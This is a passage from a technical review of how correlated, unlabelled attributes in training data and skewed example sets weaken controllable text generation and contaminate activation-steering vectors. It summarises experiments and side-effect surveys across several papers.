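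where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vae}}$ rewards reconstruction and the $\gamma$ terms are weights of 0.5 or 1. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}a}$ is high when a sentiment classifier recognises the new label in $x'$. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}z}$ is high when the encoder, on reading $x'$, recovers the same $z$ as before, which discourages it from storing sentiment there. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}c}$ applies only to the few texts with a known category, and is high when the recovered $z$ still predicts that category. After training, the model generates text using the backdoor adjustment.

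The full model removes about two-thirds of the planted link on both Yelp and the biographies. On Yelp, the match rate is 28.7 points above 50% for the conditional model and 9.8 points above it for the causal one. These proportions don't depend on the classifier's accuracy, as long as it makes the same kinds of errors on both models' texts. By the raters' figures, 26% of the link remains on Yelp and 31% in the biographies, though with samples this small the true remainder on Yelp could be zero. Fluency drops in the biographies, where perplexity rises from 17 to 32 and the raters' fluency score falls from 4.43 to 4.25 out of 5.

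Giving a model the confounder labels is less reliable. Hu and Li trained a classifier on the labelled subset, used it to predict the missing labels, and then trained a conditional model on both attributes. This lowered the match rate by 12 points for the biographies but did not lower it for Yelp.

### Stronger control with a stronger link

The version without balancing omits $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}z}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf-}c}$ but keeps the sentiment classifier. The error correction turns its 89.2% match rate on Yelp into an impossible 106%, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain, but it is fairly clearly stronger than in the conditional model.

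The sentiment classifier is a likely cause. Hu and Li trained it on the skewed reviews, and it is only 83% accurate on balanced ones, so it has probably learned to treat restaurants as a sign of praise. Writing about restaurants would then help a generator produce text that the classifier labels positive. The corresponding gender classifier is 91% accurate on balanced biographies, and in that experiment the same version of the model had a lower match rate than the conditional model rather than a higher one.

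The Yelp result fits poorly with attribute transfer. The version without balancing writes more about the linked subject than the conditional model does, yet it controls sentiment better, by 12 points. An implicit attribute therefore need not weaken control when it accompanies the wanted value. Ma and colleagues' argument depends on an implicit attribute that accompanies the unwanted value.

Adding the balancing terms then lowered the match rate by 29 points and raised control by 5. Hu and Li's experiments on rewriting sentences suggest that removing the link was not what improved control. On the Yelp collection that contains only restaurant reviews, where sentiment and category cannot be linked, the balancing terms raised control from 87.1% to 91.9%. On the skewed collection they raised it only from 75.0% to 77.0%. The terms may instead improve control by forcing the model to take the sentiment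 from the label rather than from $z$.

The conditional model's 79.1% is also better than it looks. The evaluation classifier agrees with the labels of real reviews only 87% of the time, and a 20-token fragment may well end before the customer expresses an opinion. The causal model's 96.3% exceeds the figure for real reviews, which suggests that its text is more plainly positive or negative than what customers write.

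### Headlines of the wrong length

A natural corpus may not contain a link as strong as the planted 90%. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) looked for a correlation already present in about 89,000 news articles with headlines. Their model, BART-base, reads an article and a control code ("short" or "long") and writes a headline shorter or longer than 55 characters accordingly.

A classifier that read only the article predicted the length of its headline correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tend to have longer headlines, and words such as "petfinder" and "saildrone" are associated with short ones. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by relying partly on the article instead of the code.

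BART-base complied with the requested length 89.6% of the time when it matched the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when it was the opposite length. This is a loss of control over the requested attribute, the part of attribute transfer that Hu and Li's match rate cannot detect. The loss is large for a correlation that improves a guess by only 9 points. Some of the gap may exist because a complicated story is harder to fit into 55 characters, whatever the training data contained. Both lengths were still achievable, since Chai and colleagues' test set used headlines that college students had written at both lengths for the same articles.

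Chai and colleagues tried two ways of breaking the correlation. One, inverse-propensity resampling, draws training examples with a weight of $1/p(a \mid x)$, where $p(a \mid x)$ is a classifier's estimate of how likely article $x$ is to have a headline of length $a$. If the classifier estimates a 90% chance of a long headline, the example gets a weight of 10 if its headline is actually short and about 1.1 if it is long. These weights also even out the numbers of short and long headlines, whereas the weights Hu and Li suggested have $p(a)$ in the numerator and so preserve the overall shares of the labels.

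Their other method, counterfactual self-training, creates new examples instead of repeating old ones:

1. Train a model with control codes in the usual way.
2. For each article, let it write headlines for every code except the one that describes the real headline.
3. Discard the outputs that do not have the requested attribute.
4. Add the rest to the training set and train again.

Besides headlines, they tested sentences of conference meta-reviews, where the code specifies the sentence's purpose, and search advertisements, where it specifies the kind of appeal. Both tasks have nine categories. The figures are percentages of outputs with the requested attribute:

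| Method | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes only | 78.0 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Inverse-propensity resampling | 79.0 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Counterfactual self-training | 82.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 |
| GeDi, adapted to read the input text | 82.7 | 83.7 | 77.9 |

Resampling removes more of the correlation than self-training does, but helps less. The classifier's accuracy at predicting length from the article drops from 80% to 52%, close to chance, on resampled headlines, and to 59% on the self-training data. The drop to 52% is partly a result of the method, because the resampling weights come from the same classifier's predictions. A newly trained classifier might still find a correlation.

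Resampling also repeats rare examples many times, and these can include mislabelled texts, because a text paired with the wrong label looks rare. To avoid repetition, Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 different articles, once at random and once with the propensity weights. Control was 71.9% for the random sample and 74.2% for the weighted one. On this evidence, breaking the correlation improves control of headline length by one to two points. Self-training improves it by 4.5 points, so much of its benefit probably comes from the new examples, which all match their control codes.

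Removing the filter in step 3 reduced control by 9, 7 and 12 points on the three tasks, and headlines did worse than with control codes alone. For headlines, the program only has to count characters, so filtering and scoring are both exact. For advertisements, both rely on a classifier, so the evaluation favours a method that has already used one to select its training data. Human judges put the gain at 6 points, from 52.1% to 58.4%, compared with 12 by the automatic measure.

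In one example, the standard model was asked for a short headline about an earthquake-warning app and wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?", which is seven characters too long. After self-training, the model wrote "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite". Almost any article can have a short headline, but some other counterfactuals don't make sense. Chai and colleagues point out that forcing a meta-review to describe the authors' rebuttal may lead the model to invent one.

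### News that is 70% negative

Liu and colleagues, whose 2024 paper borrowed the terms explicit and implicit attribute, changed the sentiment of the AGNews training texts so that the ratio of negative to positive items was 7:3 within every topic. They then trained systems to control topic, sentiment and toxicity together. They call this an imbalanced correlation, but the ratio is the same for all four topics, so sentiment does not depend on topic. They planted a corpus-wide tendency towards negative sentiment, the kind of tendency that Ma and colleagues had in mind.

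They compared their method, MAGIC, with eight others, seven of which used GPT-2 Medium. PriorControl, from *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), represents each attribute as a region in a space of text representations. LatentOps and MacLaSa also search such spaces. In the table below, the averages cover all three attributes. The other columns show how many points the sentiment and topic scores changed in the 7:3 setting, with separate figures for requests for negative and positive text.

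| System | Average, balanced | Average, 7:3 | Sentiment, negative requests | Sentiment, positive requests | Topic, negative requests | Topic, positive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 81.4 | 82.3 | +3 | −9 | +8 | 0 |
| LatentOps | 85.5 | 82.8 | +10 | −7 | −5 | −9 |
| Gu and colleagues | 87.4 | 83.8 | +10 | −1 | −12 | −29 |
| MacLaSa | 88.2 | 84.7 | +3 | −9 | −7 | −8 |
| PriorControl | 92.2 | 86.2 | −3 | −6 | −11 | −11 |
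| MAGIC | 92.9 | 92.6 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The averages hide the clearest effect, which is a shift towards negative text. GeDi appears to improve slightly on average with skewed data, but it became better at negative text and much worse at positive text. Every system except PriorControl scored higher for negative sentiment and lower for positive sentiment. PriorControl's scores fell for both, but more for positive text. Liu and colleagues did not skew the film reviews that supplied the sentiment labels, so the extra negativity seems to have come from the news texts, which were labelled only by topic. This leak of an implicit attribute weakens control when the user wants the opposite value.

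### Do the two settings differ only in balance?

They probably differ in more than that. For the balanced setting, Liu and colleagues reused the data of Gu and colleagues, who took equal numbers of articles from each topic but describe no step to balance sentiment. If AGNews is as negative as Ma and colleagues' figure of up to 94% suggests, the 7:3 set could be the more balanced of the two. The direction of the changes in the table is evidence against this. The two papers used different classifiers, and because much news is neutral, the measured share of negative items depends heavily on how a classifier treats neutral text.

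The balanced scores also come from different runs. Those for GeDi and for Gu and colleagues' system are identical to the scores Gu and colleagues had published, even for individual combinations, so Liu and colleagues evidently copied them. The 92.2 for PriorControl is the published score of a variant with an extra optimisation step, while the plain version scored 89.9. It is unclear which version Liu and colleagues ran on the skewed data. If it was the plain one, the drop is 3.7 points instead of 6.0.

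Reruns alone can change a score by more than the 2.7 points that LatentOps lost in the skewed setting. On the balanced data, *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* reports an average of 81.6 for LatentOps, while Liu and colleagues report 85.5, a difference of 3.9 points.

PriorControl's detailed scores raise the same doubt. A surplus of negative news should lower scores on requests for positive news but not on requests for negative news, yet PriorControl's topic scores fell by 11 points on both. For negative business news, one of the combinations that the skew favours, the topic score fell from 96.9 to 71.6. Human raters confirm that PriorControl got worse, from 3.82 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, but their ratings don't show that the imbalance was the reason. They also rated GeDi slightly lower on the skewed data, not higher.

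The skewed training set does not explain all of the difficulty with positive news. Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few example texts in the prompt, without training it. Its topic score for world news was 67.2 with negative sentiment and 54.6 with positive sentiment, and its scores for business were 86.0 and 70.5 respectively. Good news from abroad may be rare in any model's training data, or the topic classifier, which Gu and colleagues trained on AGNews, may be more likely to label a text as world news if it is about war.

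### Swapping the sentiment of a news story

MAGIC lost only 0.3 points in the skewed setting. It encodes each news item as the sum of two vectors, one for topic and one for sentiment, and turns the sum into a prefix for GPT-2. To keep the two vectors separate, training swaps them between texts. For example, it might replace the sentiment vector of a negative sports story with that of a negative business story and still require the model to reconstruct the sports story. This penalises any trace of business in the sentiment vector.

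The program also adds the topic vector of a negative sports story to the sentiment vector of a positive text. The sum has no matching text to reconstruct, so training instead requires it to be close to the average vector for real positive sports stories. These sums then serve as extra training data for rare combinations of topic and sentiment.

The separation is good but incomplete. When Liu and colleagues generated world news with sentiment vectors from other topics, the topic score fell from 90.7 to an average of 83.4, and to 74.9 when the vectors came from business news. The topic scores for sport and technology news fell by less than a point. When the method did not require swapped sums to lie near real examples, texts with a positive sentiment vector scored 20.7 for positive sentiment, compared with 60.6 for the full method.

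The ablations give the average score on the skewed data after removing parts of the method:

| Version of MAGIC | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.6 |
| No artificial points in training | 90.5 |
| No artificial points or resampling in training | 88.5 |
| No artificial points during generation | 86.9 |
| Equal numbers of points per combination during generation | 87.8 |

The last two rows complicate the claim that MAGIC works by correcting an imbalance. When a user requests positive sports news, for example, the complete method adds artificial data points for that combination before searching for a suitable prefix. This scores 5.7 points higher than adding none, while equalising the combinations scores only 0.9 higher. So during generation, MAGIC benefits less from removing a correlation than from creating one that favours the request. Without this step, its average is almost the same as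 PriorControl's 86.2.

### Combinations missing from the training data

In the extreme case, some combinations of attributes never occur in training. To test this case, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) built the CompMCTG benchmark from four collections of reviews with labels for two to four attributes (*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*). They removed certain combinations from the training set and tested systems on both the remaining and the missing ones.

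They did this at three levels. The mildest removes one combination at a time. The next removes half of them, chosen to make the pairs of attributes in training differ as much as possible from those in the test. The harshest keeps only enough combinations for each attribute value to appear. With two attributes of two values each, that could leave only positive restaurant reviews and negative reviews of other businesses, which is Hu and Li's planted link at 100%. The table gives the average accuracy over the requested attributes, first for combinations in the training data and then for missing ones.

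| System | One missing | Half missing | Fewest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 / 75.1 | 77.8 / 70.0 | 77.9 / 65.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8 / 80.4 | 81.2 / 69.8 | 79.9 / 57.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | 84.8 / 55.6 | 85.5 / 49.5 | 87.8 / 51.5 |
| PriorControl | 73.6 / 49.9 | 78.2 / 50.1 | 85.2 / 51.7 |

The gap widens as more combinations are removed from training, from about 4 points to 12 for CTRL and from 3 to 22 for the contrastive prefixes. A smaller training set can't be the main reason, since accuracy on the remaining combinations hardly changes. This is better evidence of cause than the other experiments provide, because Zhong and colleagues changed the pattern of combinations while keeping the systems and source texts the same. It shows that correlated attributes in training weaken control over unusual combinations. However, all of these attributes had labels, so the result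 applies to unlabelled ones only by analogy.

When a single combination is missing, the gap is already 29 points for Gu and colleagues' system and 24 for PriorControl. In the harshest test, it grows by about another 7 and 10 points, respectively. Gu and colleagues' method searches for places where texts with one attribute lie close to texts with the other, so it needs at least a few examples of the combination. That may also explain why its topic scores for positive news fell so far in the 7:3 setting.

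The result depends heavily on how the researcher chooses the missing half. On one of the Yelp collections, the gap for CTRL was near zero when the choice was random and 5.65% when it was deliberately difficult. A random half still contains most pairs of attributes, so a system that passes the random test may fail on data with a strong correlation.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Meta-MCTG, simulates the problem during training. It makes a trial update on one batch of texts, checks the updated model on a batch that recombines the same attributes, and then makes the real update using both losses. Accuracy on missing combinations improved in 94.4% of the cases they tested, but never by more than 3.64 points. Like reweighting, the method needs examples of different combinations, so they could not use it in the harshest test.

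### From planted links to natural corpora

None of these experiments reproduces the case that gave attribute transfer its name, the IMDb dataset, in which every text is about a film. The planted links in Yelp and the biographies are weak evidence about an attribute that never varies. A direct test would train the same model on sets of reviews in which 100%, 75% or 50% are about films, with the same balance of sentiment, and measure how often it writes about films and how well it controls sentiment. The 7:3 news experiment comes closest, but its two settings differ too much to isolate the effect.

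An experimenter who plants a link also knows which attribute to measure. A natural corpus may contain many weaker links at once, and researchers can't compute a match rate for an attribute they haven't thought of. The strength of a planted link doesn't show how common such links are, but the headline experiment suggests that even a modest one can matter.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, worked with the natural correlations among IMDb, AGNews and a corpus of toxic comments. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on all three and asked it for combinations of sentiment, topic and toxicity. Only 22% of the generated texts had all three requested attributes. Sentiment was correct in 99% of the texts, topic in 42% and toxicity in 51%.

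They then used GPT-3.5 to enlarge the training data. It labelled texts for the attributes of the other corpora, replaced broad labels with more specific ones, such as "disappointed" instead of "negative", and rewrote texts from one corpus to have an attribute from another. A news item could become an example of positive sentiment, which breaks the connection between sentiment and films. Training on the enlarged set raised the share of generated texts with all three attributes to 48%. Without the rewritten texts, the share was 30%, so rewriting contributed more than either kind of relabelling.

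Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the attributes of the output depended on one another, using mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated attributes. It fell from 0.173 to 0.042 for sentiment and topic, and from 0.331 to 0.231 for sentiment and toxicity. The requests combined the attributes evenly, so any dependence must come from the models or from the classifiers that scored the texts.

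Topic accuracy rose from 42% to 71% and toxicity accuracy from 51% to 83%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 99% to 78%. A model that treats every request as a request for sentiment will do very well on sentiment, so part of the change may come from the model responding more evenly to the three attributes. Both conditions used the same total amount of training data, so quantity cannot explain the change. The share of fully correct texts rose similarly for Llama-3.2-3B, from 26% to 44%, and for the smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B, from 19% to 35%.

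## Steering vectors and their side effects

Researchers can detect when a trained model leaks an unlabelled attribute by examining the text it generates. With a steering vector, they can also measure how far the vector itself points towards the unwanted attribute. Xenos and colleagues did this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They sorted the example instructions into five topic groups and built two example sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

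Their simplest vector is the target concept's mean activation minus the grand mean, the average of all the concepts' means. They compared it with two corrected versions. One deletes the topic direction, which requires topic labels. The other, contrastive covariance steering, is their own method and needs only the concept labels.

| Vector | Examples | Cosine with the topic direction | AxBench score |
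|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the grand mean | Natural mix | – | 0.565 |
| Minus the grand mean | Skewed | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Same, with the topic direction deleted | Skewed | 0 | 0.583 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Skewed | 0.071 | 0.543 |

The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At a cosine of 0.849, a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.85 in the topic's direction and only 0.53 in all other directions combined, including that of the concept it is supposed to strengthen. Subtracting the grand mean would have largely cancelled any skew that all ten concepts shared, so the target concept's examples were presumably more skewed than the rest.

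The deletion is the most informative of these comparisons. It uses the same skewed examples and changes only one component of the vector, yet the score recovers completely. This rules out that the skewed set produced a worse vector merely because its examples were less varied. It is less clear how the skew changed the text, because the score is a harmonic mean of three ratings and falls when any of them falls. The steered model may have written about the planted topic, expressed the concept too weakly or lost fluency.

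### Subtracting a general average

The grand mean refines mean-centring, which Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues proposed in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) for behaviours with no obvious opposite. A fantasy story, for example, has no clear opposite in the way that love has hate. Mean-centring needs only examples of the behaviour and a sample of general text.

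They write the activation at each position as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

Here $f$ is the direction of the behaviour and $\alpha_i$ is its strength. The vector $b$ is an offset common to all the model's activations, and $v_i$ covers everything else. If the $v_i$ average to zero, the mean over the examples approaches $\alpha f + b$, where $\alpha$ is the mean of the $\alpha_i$. The mean over general text is roughly $b$, and subtracting it leaves $\alpha f$.

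The offset is large enough to affect which words a steering vector promotes. Jorgensen and colleagues found that, without centring, the top words for the fantasy, science fiction and sport vectors in GPT-2 XL were nearly identical, with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" in all three lists. After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, centring raised average accuracy on six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, but it did not help at every layer.

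Mean-centring fails on skewed examples because the $v_i$ no longer average out to zero, so the topic stays in the vector, as it does in a plain difference of means. A larger example set doesn't help, since the average just converges more closely on the wrong vector. Subtracting frozen GPT-2 in focused prefix tuning has the same weakness, because the general average contains too little of what the examples share.

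This problem would be hard to see in the story experiments by Jorgensen and colleagues. Genre is largely a matter of subject, so a fantasy vector that leaks subject matter into the text is counted as successful. In one experiment, Llama 2 used the fantasy vector to continue a story about a boy kicking a football, and it added a strange creature in the garden that turned out to be a magical fairy.

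### Filtering out what other concepts share

Contrastive covariance steering adds a filter to the grand-mean vector. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the mean activation $\mu_c$ of each concept $c$, and average these means to get the grand mean $\mu_G$.
2. Measure how far each concept's examples lie from the grand mean along every direction. A matrix $S_c$ holds these mean squared distances.
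3. Subtract the other concepts' average matrix, multiplied by a penalty $r$, from the target's matrix: $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{other}}$.
4. Find the $k$ directions, all at right angles, along which $A_t$ is largest. These are its leading eigenvectors, and they form the columns of a matrix $W_t$.
5. Keep only the part of the grand-mean vector that lies along those directions: $v_t = W_t W_t^{\top}(\mu_t - \mu_G)$.

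A direction remains if the target concept's examples extend far along it and the other concepts' examples do not. The penalty $r$ determines how much weight the other concepts get.

An invented case shows why the penalty matters. Suppose there are ten concepts, and that 90% of the target's examples concern one topic, compared with 10% of the examples for each of the others. Let the concept and the topic be directions of equal length at right angles. The target's examples then have a mean squared distance from the grand mean of 0.81 along the concept and 0.61 along the topic. For the other concepts, the figures are 0.01 and 0.10. If the filter keeps a single direction, the results are:

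| Penalty $r$ | Cosine of the vector with the topic |
|---|---|
| No filter | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.14 |

With $r = 1$ the filter has no effect, because the target's examples extend much further than the others in both directions. A heavier penalty works because the other concepts' examples vary ten times as much along the topic as along the target concept. If no other concept involved the topic, this difference would disappear, and no value of $r$ would reduce the topic's share of the vector. The method therefore needs other concepts whose examples involve the same topic, though it doesn't need topic labels.

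The ablations by Xenos and colleagues fit this account. The filter did markedly worse when it could compare the target only with a general class of concept-free text than when it could compare it with five to ten other concepts. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 concepts and declined with 50. A larger pool may include concepts related to the target, in which case the filter also removes part of the wanted signal.

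The filter also helped on ordinary AxBench data with no planted skew. Across three models, it raised the score of the grand-mean vector by 0.17 to 0.19 and that of a plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36. Ordinary example sets therefore probably also contain a lot of unwanted material. For a concept about dates in computer code, the plain vector in Qwen3-8B mainly promoted "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the filtered one promoted programming terms such as "datetime" and "strftime".

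Part of the gain comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, whereas a plain difference of means has only its strength to adjust. On Gemma-2-9B, the plain vector scored 0.48. The filtered vector scored 0.70 with the same $k$ and $r$ for every concept and 0.84 when they were chosen for each concept, so more than half of the improvement on that model remains without per-concept tuning.

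### A vector that carried the answer

An answer label can contaminate a vector just as a topic can, as happened in Yuan and Vlachos's study of contradictions. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, handled simple inferences almost perfectly but recognised none of 4,957 contradictions. When they applied their success-minus-failure vector only to the kinds of question the model had been getting wrong, accuracy rose to 100%, as if the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

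They then applied the same vector to 500 questions of kinds the model already answered well, where the right answer was always "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were false claims of contradiction. An improvement in reasoning should not have caused these errors, but a simple bias towards the answer "contradiction" would.

Further tests support the second reading. Adding the vector only at the token where the model gives its answer produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced none. Yuan and Vlachos also added a constant directly to the logits of the answer labels. On three other reasoning benchmarks, this gave the same accuracy as the vector, though with only 100 questions in each.

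The size of the damage is less certain. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes the contradictions without harming the other answers, but their table of strengths contradicts this. In the table, accuracy on the mixed benchmark is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and falls to 68% at 1.5, the strength they chose. If the table is correct, a lower strength would have fixed the contradictions without harming the other answers, and the 40.4% figure is partly the result of steering too strongly.

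In one control, they shuffled the success and failure labels before building the vector, and the shuffled vector still turned every "entailment" answer on the contradiction items into "contradiction". Random groups should have nearly the same mean, but scaling the difference between their means to a fixed length magnifies any small difference that remains. That difference most likely lies where the examples vary most, which in this dataset is between the two answers. A vector built from randomly divided examples is therefore not a neutral baseline, because it can still pick up the main ways the examples vary.

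### How steering one behaviour changes others

Studies of a single concept can miss side effects that nobody thought to measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, giving examples and disclosing uncertainty. They built a vector for each by contrasting prompts that express the behaviour with prompts that suppress it. In each of three models, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Ong and colleagues then measured how each of these vectors affected all the other behaviours.

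They steered each model at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four samples per strength, which comes to about 128,000 texts per model. A judge model then scored every text for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ as the strength of vector $i$ increased. The average slope is one entry in the cross-effect matrix:

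$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} b_{ijp}$$

where $b_{ijp}$ is the slope for one prompt and $P$ the number of prompts. Multiplying the entry by the range of strengths gives the total change. For example, if the score for giving examples rises from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −0.04 to 0.04, the slope is 5 and the total change is 0.4 points. Fitting a slope uses all five strengths, so the result depends less on which one the researcher happens to choose. Ong and colleagues restricted each range to strengths at which the text did not become repetitive or garbled.

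| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects, share of pairs | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained by one pattern | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Correlation between halves of the prompts | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was small on a four-point scale, but some changes were large. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain policies clearly raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering it towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92.

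Several checks make it unlikely that these effects are noise. With thousands of pairs to test, some would look significant by chance, so Ong and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Separate halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, and a judge from another model family ranked the texts it rescored in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93). Human ratings gave weaker support. When one author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the intended level for only four.

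Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This check covered just six cells of the matrix and one random seed, and it provides little evidence about where the side effects come from. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular feature, so it would leave most behaviours unchanged whether or not the other vectors were contaminated.

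The pattern that explains about 64% of the variance runs from elaboration to terseness. Vectors at one end produce more initiative, explanation and step-by-step help, and those at the other produce shorter, punchier text. A judge that rewards length cannot fully explain this, because one pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the length of each response. In unsteered text, the largest pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the 67 behaviours do not naturally rise and fall together. The elaboration pattern accounts for the largest changes better than for the typical one, and roughly half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside it.

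### Opposite effects in the two directions

Side effects are often not mutual. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with a significant effect both ways, the two effects have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty makes it less thorough. Most of these pairs held up in further tests on separate halves of the prompts.

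The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict cases where steering towards one behaviour increases a second, but steering towards the second reduces the first. Across the three models, the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours that Ong and colleagues had left out of the fit, and the best variant explained 23%.

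They had more success with a method that follows the vector through the model. Using only unsteered text, they learned how activations at the steered layer relate to activations a few layers later, and trained a linear probe to recognise each behaviour there. The predicted effect is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j \rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $W$ the map between layers and $r_j$ the probe. Among the strongest tenth of the predictions, the sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The predictions are much less useful for size. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other vectors identified the largest effects better than this method did.

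### Broader surveys and the comparison with prompting

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used fewer targets but more varied tests. They applied five steering methods to three models to change refusals, bias or hallucination, and measured the effects across nine areas, including reasoning, honesty and social behaviour. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

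$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $D$ is the collection of test sets outside the target area and $y_d$ the score on one of them. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If four scores change by 2 points and a fifth by 20, the average change is 5.6 but the entanglement is 9.1. Squaring also removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an equal deterioration.

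All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, deteriorated by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about what causes these changes.

These surveys don't show whether steering is worse than the alternatives. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, building its vectors with the contrasting-prompt method used for persona vectors. Steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 79 and 82 for two prompted models. That average includes trials at the highest steering strengths, where relevance approached zero, so a carefully tuned vector would have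 done better. Steering slightly outperformed prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but did much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

A fairer comparison covers side effects across the whole range of steering strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* does this for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Its 15 measures cover how strongly the text expresses the target concept, how much fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety decline, and how the method depends on its training examples. Any activation method that expressed the target more strongly than the better of two prompting baselines also caused larger combined side effects. One learned method, A-PSR, raised concept expression in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points on a two-point scale, with an average normalised decline of 0.12 on the other measures.

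Steering may still suit some purposes, because some vectors have a stronger effect than the prompt and a developer may accept the side effects to get it. The combined score also depends on the weight given to each measure. The 23 methods do not include contrastive covariance steering, which outperformed a one-sentence instruction on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models that Xenos and colleagues tested. On AxBench, however, the instruction scored higher, at about 1.0, while contrastive covariance steering scored 0.78 on Llama and 0.84 on Gemma.

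Of the measures in these surveys, relevance to the instruction bears most directly on attribute transfer. We would expect relevance to drop if an unlabelled topic were taking over, but it would also drop if the wanted trait crowded out the question or the text became incoherent. Relevance and fluency scores don't identify what replaced the missing content. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, both declined further when the prompts were in languages other than English, while the target trait often remained as strong.

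### Skewed examples or links inside the model

A steering vector can have side effects even if the examples used to make it are not skewed. The model itself may link two features, so that a vector for one also changes the other. Thoroughness and length are probably linked in this way, since it is hard to be thorough in one line.

In the simplest model, the change in an unwanted attribute is the sum of two parts:

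$$\text{change} = L + (\pi_+ - \pi_-)\,K$$

As before, $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the attribute's shares among the examples with and without the concept. $L$ is the change that a clean concept vector would cause, and $K$ is the change from adding the attribute's direction at full weight. A survey that builds one vector per behaviour measures only the total change. A change of 30 points could come entirely from the link, entirely from the skew, or from any mixture of the two.

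Building the vector several times with different skews would separate the two. Suppose the change is 30 points when the skew is 0.8, 10 when the examples are balanced and −10 when the skew is −0.8. Then $L$ is 10 and $K$ is 25, so two-thirds of the original side effect came from the examples. The comparison is fair only if each vector pushes equally hard along the concept. Scaling them all to the same length would not achieve this, because less of a contaminated vector's length lies along the concept.

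Skewed examples can produce the opposite signs that Ong and colleagues found, even without complicated links inside the model. Suppose that thoroughness and uncertainty are separate directions at right angles. Thorough example answers might contain more caveats, which would add some uncertainty to the thoroughness vector. Examples of uncertainty might be brief admissions of ignorance, which would add some negative thoroughness to the uncertainty vector. If these unintended components had weights of 0.4 and −0.3, the thoroughness vector would increase uncertainty and the uncertainty vector would reduce thoroughness, although the cosine between the two vectors would be only 0.09. Forecasting doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it starts from the finished vector, which already includes any contamination from the examples.

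Other experiments can distinguish the causes more directly:

| Experiment | If the examples cause the side effect | If the model links the two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the vector from balanced examples | It shrinks | It remains |
| Reverse the skew | It changes sign | It keeps its sign |
| Delete the unwanted direction from the vector | It disappears and the target effect remains | It returns at later layers, or the target effect weakens too |
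| Request the behaviour in a prompt, without examples | It usually disappears | It usually remains |

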